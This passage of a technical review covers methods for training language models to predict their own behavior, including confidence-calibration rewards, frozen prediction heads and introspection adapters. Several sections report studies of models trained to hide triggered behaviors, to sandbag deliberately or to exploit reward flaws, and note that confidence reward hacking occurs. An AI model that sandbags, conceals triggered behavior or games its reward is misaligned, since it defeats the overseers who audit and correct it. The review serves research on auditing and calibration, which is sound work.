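Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, keep the two rewards apart. Their method, DCPO, builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same question. One training step works as follows:

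1. The model writes eight responses to a question. Each has an answer block, with the reasoning and the final answer, then a marker and a confidence block with a number.
2. A program checks each final answer. The answer reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each response gets a confidence target halfway between its own result and the success rate of the group.
4. The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target.
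5. The trainers convert each kind of reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
6. A mask applies the answer advantage only to the tokens of the answer block, and the confidence advantage only to those of the confidence block. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time.)

Suppose six of the eight answers are right. The group's success rate is 0.75, so the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets a confidence reward of −0.525. This reward lowers the probability of writing "0.9" after this answer but doesn't directly change the probability of the answer itself.

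In symbols, the training step increases

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\Big[\sum_{j\in\text{answer}}\hat\rho_{i,j}A_i^{\text{answer}}+\sum_{j\in\text{confidence}}\hat\rho_{i,j}A_i^{\text{confidence}}\Big]$$

where $G$ is the number of responses, $|o_i|$ is the length of response $i$, each $A$ is an advantage and $\hat\rho$ corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the response. The behavior term would multiply the answer tokens by the confidence reward, and no such product appears.

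Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks. DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. GRPO with only the answer reward reached 60.4% accuracy. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO again matched GRPO's accuracy, while RLCR was about three points lower. DCPO also ranked above RLCR for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

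The accuracy gap between DCPO and RLCR is less certain than the average suggests. About three fifths of the gap comes from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems a year. On MATH-500, the largest of the five benchmarks, both methods scored 90.2%. Ma and colleagues repeated the evaluation on the small benchmarks four times, but they report no margins of error across training runs.

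They also tried leaving the GRPO model unchanged and training a classifier to predict whether its answers were right. Accuracy stayed at 60.4%, but the calibration error was 0.271 and the AUROC 0.575. They conclude that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representations too much for such methods to work. The classifier is weak evidence for this because it was a small network that received only the probabilities of likely tokens, not the internal representations. For their classifier, Damani and colleagues used a second 7-billion-parameter language model that took the question and the whole solution as input. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, where it equaled RLCR.

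### Problems with the argument for DCPO

Ma and colleagues argue that joint rewards create a basic conflict between accuracy and calibration. If a model tends to be more confident in its right answers, training that makes right answers more common also makes confident answers more common. They prove that the accuracy gradient therefore opposes the calibration gradient when the model is overconfident.

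The proof treats the success rate as fixed when it calculates the calibration gradient. But a higher success rate also narrows the gap between an excessive confidence and the truth. Let $c$ be the average confidence, $t$ the success rate, $R$ the result of a response (1 or 0) and $\phi$ its confidence. If the calibration error is $(c-t)^2$, counting this effect changes their measure of how well the two gradients agree from $-2(c-t)\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)$ to

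$$2(c-t)\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\big]$$

The covariance can't exceed the variance here, because $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. So for an overconfident model this expression is never negative, and the conflict disappears.

RLCR still lost accuracy in their experiments, and two features of its reward could explain why. Two right answers with different confidences get different rewards, so training can discourage good reasoning that was followed by a poor confidence estimate. The reward $p^2$ also favors improvement on easy questions over hard ones. Raising the chance of success $p$ from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the reward, but raising it from 20% to 30% adds only 0.05. This would fit RLCR's equal score on MATH-500 and its large loss on AIME, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation offsets some of the effect.

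Another problem is that the theorem behind DCPO assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but DCPO uses absolute error, which isn't one. Tan and colleagues make the same objection. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time, can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and writes large groups of responses. The confidence target is 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. Average absolute error is lowest when the model reports the more common target, 85%. Average squared error is lowest when it reports the mean of the targets across its responses, 70%. For a question it gets right 30% of the time, absolute error favors reporting 15%.

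It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. If the group's success rate is the only target, absolute error rewards roughly honest reports, because the typical group rate is close to the true one. Yet that version was worse calibrated, as the ablations show. (An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see what the part contributes.)

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
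| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Only the group's success rate as target | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Only the response's own result as target | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Without decoupling | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| With off-policy confidence training | 56.3% | 0.223 |

The drop without decoupling shows that DCPO's confidence reward works badly as part of a joint reward. Ma and colleagues take it as proof that decoupling is essential, but RLCR also uses a joint reward and its calibration error was 0.139, so the result doesn't show that joint rewards calibrate badly in general. Deliberate failure probably didn't cause the drop, because with large groups DCPO's reward without decoupling still increases with the chance of success.

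The off-policy result is harder to interpret. It seems to come from a model that Ma and colleagues trained with GRPO and then for 80 more steps with only a Brier reward. If that reward also trained the answers, the lost accuracy could be the start of the collapse that Damani and colleagues observed. If the mask kept the reward from training the answers, the loss would be a side effect of shared weights. The run also replaced absolute error with the Brier penalty, so timing wasn't the only change.

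The mask controls which tokens a reward trains, but updates from the confidence block still change weights that the model uses to answer, which is also how drift arose in the fine-tuning experiments. In DCPO the answer reward probably hides much of this drift, because it corrects any that makes answers wrong. It doesn't correct drift in tone, in willingness to refuse or in the choice between two correct methods. Besides accuracy and calibration, Ma and colleagues report response length, which was almost the same as with GRPO. A better test would compare the full range of answers from DCPO and GRPO models trained on the same questions.

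### Later comparisons of RLCR and DCPO

Two other teams trained Qwen3-8B with both methods while testing their own methods. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, repeated each main run with three random seeds. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, used eight mathematics benchmarks. The teams chose different benchmarks, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

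| Experiment | Accuracy, answer reward only | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, DCPO | Calibration error, RLCR | Calibration error, DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Ma and colleagues, programming | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% | 0.186 | 0.175 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| Fan and colleagues, programming | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 0.075 | 0.153 |
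| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 0.145 | 0.122 |

In all five experiments, DCPO was about as accurate as training on answers alone, or slightly better. RLCR lost two to four points of accuracy in four of the experiments but was the more accurate method in the one by Wang and colleagues. The mask therefore seems to protect accuracy fairly reliably, and a joint reward sometimes does.

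The claim that DCPO is better calibrated is less well supported. Any advantage it showed was small, and Fan and colleagues found it clearly worse on mathematics and programming. On mathematics, the difference was several times the variation between their runs.

Absolute error, rather than the mask, may have caused this. Fan and colleagues kept DCPO's separate rewards for different parts of the output but trained the confidence with squared error. Their method was more accurate and better calibrated than both RLCR and DCPO in both domains. However, they also calculated the confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model write a number, and gave more weight to answers whose results differed from the stated confidence, so the improvement can't be attributed to squared error alone. Nobody has yet tested DCPO with only its scoring rule changed.

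The later work also weakens the case against training confidence after the answers. Wang and colleagues tested ReDoubt, a two-stage method that trains only the confidence of a model that has already learned to answer. Its accuracy was 65.6%, compared with 64.2% for training on answers alone. Its calibration error was 0.169, higher than for RLCR or DCPO, but on general questions unlike the training data, its error was 0.240, lower than for RLCR (0.312) or DCPO (0.324).

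### Confidence values that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes. Wang and colleagues found that three untrained models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many answers were wrong. They also proved that the training signal for a confidence value is proportional to how often the model tries it. During RLCR training, the calibration error fell but the AUROC didn't improve, because the model mostly shifted between a few confidence values it used often. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

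To fix this, they fine-tune the model on a fixed set of its own responses before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and label each with a confidence halfway between that response's result and the model's success rate on the question. They balance the data so that every label is equally common. The model learns the confidence label for every response, but it learns the reasoning and answer only from correct responses, so it doesn't imitate its mistakes.

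Starting from this model reduced calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 for RLCR and from 0.122 to 0.104 for DCPO, without lowering the accuracy of either. The record becomes outdated as the model improves, but by then reinforcement learning is producing new results.

Limited exploration may also explain why confidence reward hacking is so erratic. A model can't learn that a non-answer with zero confidence earns a high reward if it never produces one. If so, teaching a model to use low confidence values would make it more likely to hack an unsafe joint reward, so trainers should check the reward first.

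### Choosing between a safe joint reward and a mask

A mask needs a clean boundary between answering and judging the answer, but that boundary can be blurry because a model may weigh its chances of success in the middle of its reasoning. A safe joint reward doesn't need the boundary, so trainers can let the model discuss its uncertainty wherever that helps.

Trainers may raise the weight of the Brier penalty to improve calibration, but if it exceeds the weight of correctness, the joint reward starts to favor wrong answers. Even weights below that limit can involve a compromise. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) varied the weight and found that the model traded accuracy for calibration, with no setting that consistently improved both.

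For self-prediction in general, the mask's more important advantage is that it works without any reward for the behavior being predicted. RLCR is safe because a question has a right answer, and the reward for finding it outweighs the reward for being predictable. If a model forecasts how often it will choose one of two equally acceptable replies, there is no correctness reward, so the Brier penalty would push it toward always choosing the same one. With the mask, accuracy stayed at 62.0% even when the only reward was the Brier reward. But without an answer reward, nothing corrects the drift through shared weights, so trainers would need to measure the behavior again or keep the forecast's weights separate.

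## Tests of separate prediction heads and adapters

A mask keeps the confidence reward from training the answers directly, but answers and confidence still share weights. Trainers can avoid the sharing by freezing the model and putting the self-prediction into new weights. Write $\theta$ for the frozen weights and $\phi$ for the new ones. The average score becomes

$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[S(q_{\theta,\phi},a)\big]$$

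Training changes only $\phi$, which affects the forecast but not the policy, so the gradient has no behavior term. Training also has no side effect, because $\theta$ stays fixed.

### What changes while the new weights are on

With a LoRA adapter, a layer that used to turn its input $x$ into $Wx$ computes

$$Wx+BAx$$

where $A$ and $B$ are small trained matrices. Switching the adapter off removes $BAx$, and the model again gives every output exactly the probability it had before training. A KL penalty, by contrast, can only limit drift.

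An adapter can change anything the model writes while it is on, so the model is in effect a different one. Blandfort and Pawar found drift in models whose adapters were on. Switching the adapters on only for forecasts would remove that drift, but the forecasts would then have to match the original behavior. The likeliest reading of their results is that this would make Llama's forecasts less accurate and Qwen's more accurate.

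A prediction head can stay on while the model acts if it only reads activations and sends nothing back. An adapter can keep influencing the model's behavior later in a conversation, even after it is switched off. This happens when the model reuses results it computed with the adapter on, which it stores in its key-value cache, a record of intermediate results for the text it has processed. Discarding those results solves this, but the written forecast can still influence the model if it stays in the context.

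### An early head for predicting correct answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added a head to Anthropic's models to estimate the probability that the model would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question from the model and trained the head on how many were correct.

However, they fine-tuned the whole model along with the head. The labels were frozen, but training could still change the model's answers as a side effect, so anyone who wanted the original answers would have had to keep a copy of the original model.

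After the largest model was trained on trivia questions alone, its estimates had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On tasks it had not trained on, the AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic but only 0.687 for writing Python functions and 0.606 for filling in the last word of a story. Training on all four tasks raised the AUROC for Python and stories to more than 0.85. The estimates also changed with information in the prompt. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, the estimate rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a relevant encyclopedia article.

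Such a head might learn only how hard questions are in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of the same size trained on different text. They looked at trivia questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. Each model's estimates averaged just 5.5 to 7 percentage points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right. The head had therefore learned something about its own model, but general difficulty probably explained most of its success.

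### IntroLM, a classifier that reads an added token

Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *IntroLM*, predict whether a model will answer correctly without changing how it answers. Their purpose is practical: a system can let a small model handle the prompts it is likely to get right and send the others to a larger model. Each prediction works as follows:

1. The system adds a special token to the end of the prompt.
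2. The model processes the prompt and the added token together. Each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the added token can gather information from the whole prompt without affecting it.
3. A small classifier turns the activations at the added token into a probability that the answer will be correct.
4. The system leaves the added token out of the key-value cache and starts the answer from the last token of the original prompt.

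In the simpler version, the trainers freeze the entire model. They train only the classifier and the added token's embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the network. The stronger version also trains a LoRA adapter that acts only on the added token. If $H$ contains the inputs to a layer at every position in the text, the layer computes

$$HW+(H\,\Delta W)\odot M$$

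where $\Delta W$ is the adapter's change to the weights, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the mask $M$ is 1 at the added token and 0 everywhere else. The prompt still passes through the original weights, so both versions leave the model's answers unchanged. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) uses a similar gate for a different purpose, to let a model predict several tokens at once while its ordinary outputs stay the same.

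To create the labels, the researchers had Qwen3-8B answer 136,515 questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and had another language model judge the answers. They did the same with 97,074 HotpotQA questions, whose prompts are about five times as long. The table gives the AUROC of several predictors.

| Predictor | General questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifier (DeBERTa) | 0.758 | 0.718 |
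| Classifier on the prompt's last token | 0.871 | 0.810 |
| Added token, frozen model | 0.857 | — |
| Added token with its own adapter | 0.891 | 0.863 |

With the model frozen, reading the added token worked slightly worse than reading the last token of the prompt, so the improvement came from the adapter. The adapter lets the model do extra computation for the forecast, which seems to matter most for long prompts.

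A high AUROC doesn't guarantee calibration, and the training loss distorted the probabilities by giving extra weight to the rarer outcome. Qwen3-8B got about 79% of the general questions right. If the weights fully balanced right and wrong answers, a forecast of 50% would minimize the loss on a question with a 79% chance of success. Anyone who needed actual success rates would have to correct for this.

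### What freezing the model costs

A head can use only what the frozen activations contain, and training shaped those activations for writing text rather than making forecasts. *Medusa* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this limits heads in a simple case of self-prediction, guessing which tokens a model is about to write. The model normally writes one token at a time. With Medusa, it checks several guesses at once and keeps the acceptable ones, so it writes faster when the heads guess better.

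The table shows results for the chat model Vicuna-7B. GPT-4 graded the quality of its replies on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What the trainers changed | Speed relative to the original | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 6.17 |
| Only the heads | 2.18 | 6.23 |
| Heads and model, without safeguards | — | 5.93 |
| Heads and model, with safeguards | 2.83 | 6.18 |

Freezing the model therefore made it about 23% slower than joint training did. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the speeds were 2.33 with freezing and 2.83 with joint training, a loss of about 18%. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) also found that training the model along with its heads consistently improved predictions of the second token ahead.

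Quality dropped without safeguards, as one would expect when weights are shared. To prevent this, Cai and colleagues trained the heads alone before training everything together, changed the model's weights more slowly than the heads', and kept training the model on next-token prediction. When they had to use text the model had written, they also added a KL penalty for diverging from the original model, which they recovered by switching an adapter off. Without that penalty, quality usually fell even when they trained no heads. Some of the damage from joint training may therefore come from the fine-tuning text rather than from self-prediction.

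An unchanged quality score is also much weaker evidence than unchanged weights. A model could refuse more requests of one kind and fewer of another and still get the same average grade. The grades in the table are too imprecise to detect small changes, since the version with frozen weights scored 0.06 higher than the original.

That difference could be noise or could come from how Medusa selects which guesses to keep. One of its acceptance rules keeps any guess to which the original model assigns a high enough probability, which doesn't preserve the original probabilities. Under this rule, the heads can change the text even though the model's weights are frozen. Similarly, a system that uses IntroLM's forecasts to choose between two models changes the answers users receive. Freezing the weights guarantees the original behavior only if the forecasts don't influence how the system produces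 its output.

### One adapter trained on many versions of a model

IntroLM's classifier learns to forecast one model. An adapter that has learned to describe many fine-tuned versions of a model might also work on a new version, so trainers wouldn't have to refit it after every change. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making 4,760 versions of the same model. Each version had a topic, such as basketball, that it brought up only when the prompt began with a secret code.

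They trained one adapter on 4,660 of these versions so that, with the adapter on, each version would name its topic when asked about it without the code. On the remaining 100 versions of Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. But on versions that had learned a news story instead of a hidden topic, the same adapter's answers scored only 1.25 as descriptions of the story. An adapter trained on news stories scored 4.22 on those versions but 1.22 on the ones with hidden topics.

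The researchers also trained adapters to report the three digits at the start of the secret code. The adapters got 0 out of 100 right for each of five models, about what guessing would achieve. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can recognize a code without being able to work backward to it. If so, a report can correctly describe what a model does but not when it does it, which isn't enough to forecast the model's behavior.

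Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, achieved much broader transfer with a larger model and more varied training data. They made 682 versions of Llama-3.3-70B in eight categories, including harmful role-play, odd habits, behaviors that need a trigger, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They trained their main adapter on six categories containing 598 versions. They first trained it to describe each behavior correctly, then sampled its reports on versions they had held back and trained it to favor accurate reports over inaccurate ones.

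They tested adapters on models that other methods had produced. (The sandbagging test used an adapter trained on seven categories.)

| Tested models | With the adapter | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models trained to hide a behavior (AuditBench) | An AI investigator succeeded in 59% of runs | 53% with the next-best tool |
| 9 models trained to obey harmful requests in code | Success in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for 7 models | — |
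| 1 model trained to exploit flaws in its reward | Admitted 16 of 52 behaviors | 2 without the adapter |
| 2 models that secretly sandbag | 33.0% of reports claimed sandbagging | 15.8% for similar models that don't sandbag |

The success rates measure how often a behavior was found, not how accurate individual reports were. In the first test, the investigator made ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right. In the second, a summary of many reports produced five guesses. Direct questioning gave at least one correct report for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer must still pick out a correct report from the wrong ones.

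The reports also left out important details. They showed that models had stopped refusing harmful requests but never included the codes. For the model trained to exploit its reward, they listed many separate habits but never that it was trying to get a high reward. Reports on the sandbagging models often described a password or a subject from the adapter's training data.

### False reports and behaviors the model always had

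False reports are common enough to limit what an auditor can conclude. If one model in ten sandbags and the rates in the table hold generally, a single report of sandbagging would have only about a 19% chance of being true. Comparing many reports from each model would be more informative, but Shenoy and colleagues tested only two sandbagging models, and these might share some feature unrelated to sandbagging with the sandbagging models in the training data.

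When they applied the adapter to the original Llama model, which had no implanted behavior, many of the resulting reports described behaviors from the training data. If every model used in training has a behavior to report, little in that training teaches the adapter to report none. In one comparison, adapters that had also trained on harmless role-play correctly described AuditBench behaviors in 25.6% of reports on average, down from 40.5% without the role-play data. The researchers suggest that the many examples of benign behavior had biased the adapters against reporting harmful behavior.

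Developers who want self-predictions mostly care about a model's existing behavior rather than newly implanted behavior. Shenoy and colleagues tested adapters on both, using two behaviors from AuditBench. When they implanted the behaviors after training an adapter, it reported them correctly 22% and 26% of the time. When the model already had the behaviors before adapter training, the rates were 8% and 10%. Without an adapter, the models never reported either behavior. These adapters can therefore extract some information about existing behavior, but they are much better at finding changes made after their training.

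Verbal descriptions are also less precise than forecasts. "I add errors when asked to fix spelling" doesn't give the probability that the model will add errors to the next document, so a scoring rule can't grade it. An adapter for self-prediction would need labels that give rates, like those Blandfort and Pawar used.

### Changes in safety that nobody implanted

Implanted behaviors are convenient because researchers know the right answer in advance. But in practice, a company might fine-tune a model on customer-service conversations and accidentally make it more willing to help with fraud. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied changes like this in 213 fine-tuned models published by other people. They tested each model with 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and compared its compliance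 with the original model's.

They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. They tested a standard adapter, which receives only the original layer's input, and a new design called DAIA, which separately processes the layer's output and the change from fine-tuning. They also trained probes on the model's activations. The table shows how often each method got the direction of the change right.

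| Test | Base model | Most common training label | Probe | Standard adapter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| New models, familiar categories | Gemma3-12B | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Gemma3-12B | 45.0% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
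| New models, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| New models, new categories | Gemma3-12B | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

Without any adapter, the models were right less than a third of the time in every test. The adapters did much better, but when both the models and the categories were new, the standard adapter was less accurate than always giving the most common training label. DAIA beat that rule by eight points for Qwen but by less than one for Gemma. Accuracy alone understates what the adapters learned, because the rule never identifies the rarer kinds of change. Even so, a developer could hardly rely on the adapters in place of safety tests.

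The probes were competitive throughout, and Yoshida and colleagues accept that the classification results don't establish a clear practical advantage for adapters. Unlike a probe, an adapter can write a detailed account of what changed. On that task, both kinds of adapter gave better results than asking the models directly, and DAIA did best with both base models.

### Refitting the module after further training

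A head or adapter learns to interpret the activations of particular models. If developers train the model further, the same activations may no longer mean the same thing. The probe results suggest how much accuracy could fall. On new categories, the Qwen probe was right 64.8% of the time for models in its training data and 45.0% of the time for other models fine-tuned from the same base. For Gemma, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 47.1%. Differences between the two groups of models may explain part of the drop.

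Retraining the added weights can take little compute. Cai and colleagues trained heads for a 7-billion-parameter model in about five hours on one processor. Replacing the labels is probably more work, because they describe what the old model did. Updating IntroLM's general question set, for example, would mean running the new model on more than 100,000 questions and judging the answers again.

As with fine-tuning on frozen labels, developers can avoid most of this by training self-prediction last. A model that keeps changing would need regular refitting, or an adapter trained across many versions. Training such an adapter takes a lot of data at first, since Yoshida and colleagues needed about 324,000 responses to label their 213 models, but applying it to each new version then takes little work.

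### Whether the model knows what the module reports

A prediction module can be accurate without access to the model it predicts. Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues trained IntroLM on Qwen3-8B to predict whether the smaller Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly. It achieved an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.842 when IntroLM was trained on Qwen3-1.7B itself. Either the forecasts depend mainly on how hard the questions are, or the larger model's greater ability makes up for its lack of access to the smaller one. Either way, a developer could get nearly the same forecasts from a separate model.

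Implanted behaviors are better evidence that the information comes from the model itself, because general knowledge can't reveal which behavior a particular version has learned. Shenoy and colleagues also found that on Qwen3-14B, the smallest possible LoRA adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a full adapter. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations of a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Such a small addition can hardly contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviors, so it more likely prompts the model to describe what its weights already contain. But the researchers don't claim that the reports are introspection in the sense of Binder and colleagues.

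Information can guide a model's behavior without being available for its reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much each one cared about a washing machine's noise or price. Partway through training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports of how much weight it gave each feature correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the correlation between reports and choices rose to 0.83, although the model had never trained on such reports.

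Atkinson and colleagues tested whether choices and reports used the same parts of the network. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters on new characters, adding one adapter in each pair to the early version of the model and the other to the later version. They then measured how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't, where 1 would mean identical patterns. This supports the idea that accurate reports draw on what guides the choices, though the overlap was partial. A similar comparison could show whether a prediction head uses information about what drives the model's behavior or just about how difficult the question is.

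A module might therefore report something that affects the model's behavior but that the model can't report without the module. This may not matter for oversight, because an auditor can use an adapter's report of a hidden behavior even if the model denies the behavior when the adapter is off. But users who talk to the model without the adapter still get the denial, and the model can't use the report when it decides whether to attempt a task or warn someone about a likely mistake.

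Developers could send questions about the model's behavior to the version with the adapter on, but they would need a reliable way to recognize such questions, which can come up in the middle of other work. They could instead put the module's forecast into the model's context, but reading the forecast may change the behavior it describes. Training the model to repeat the module's forecasts would make the knowledge available everywhere, but it would also put forecasts and behavior back into the same weights and bring back the drift that freezing was meant to prevent.
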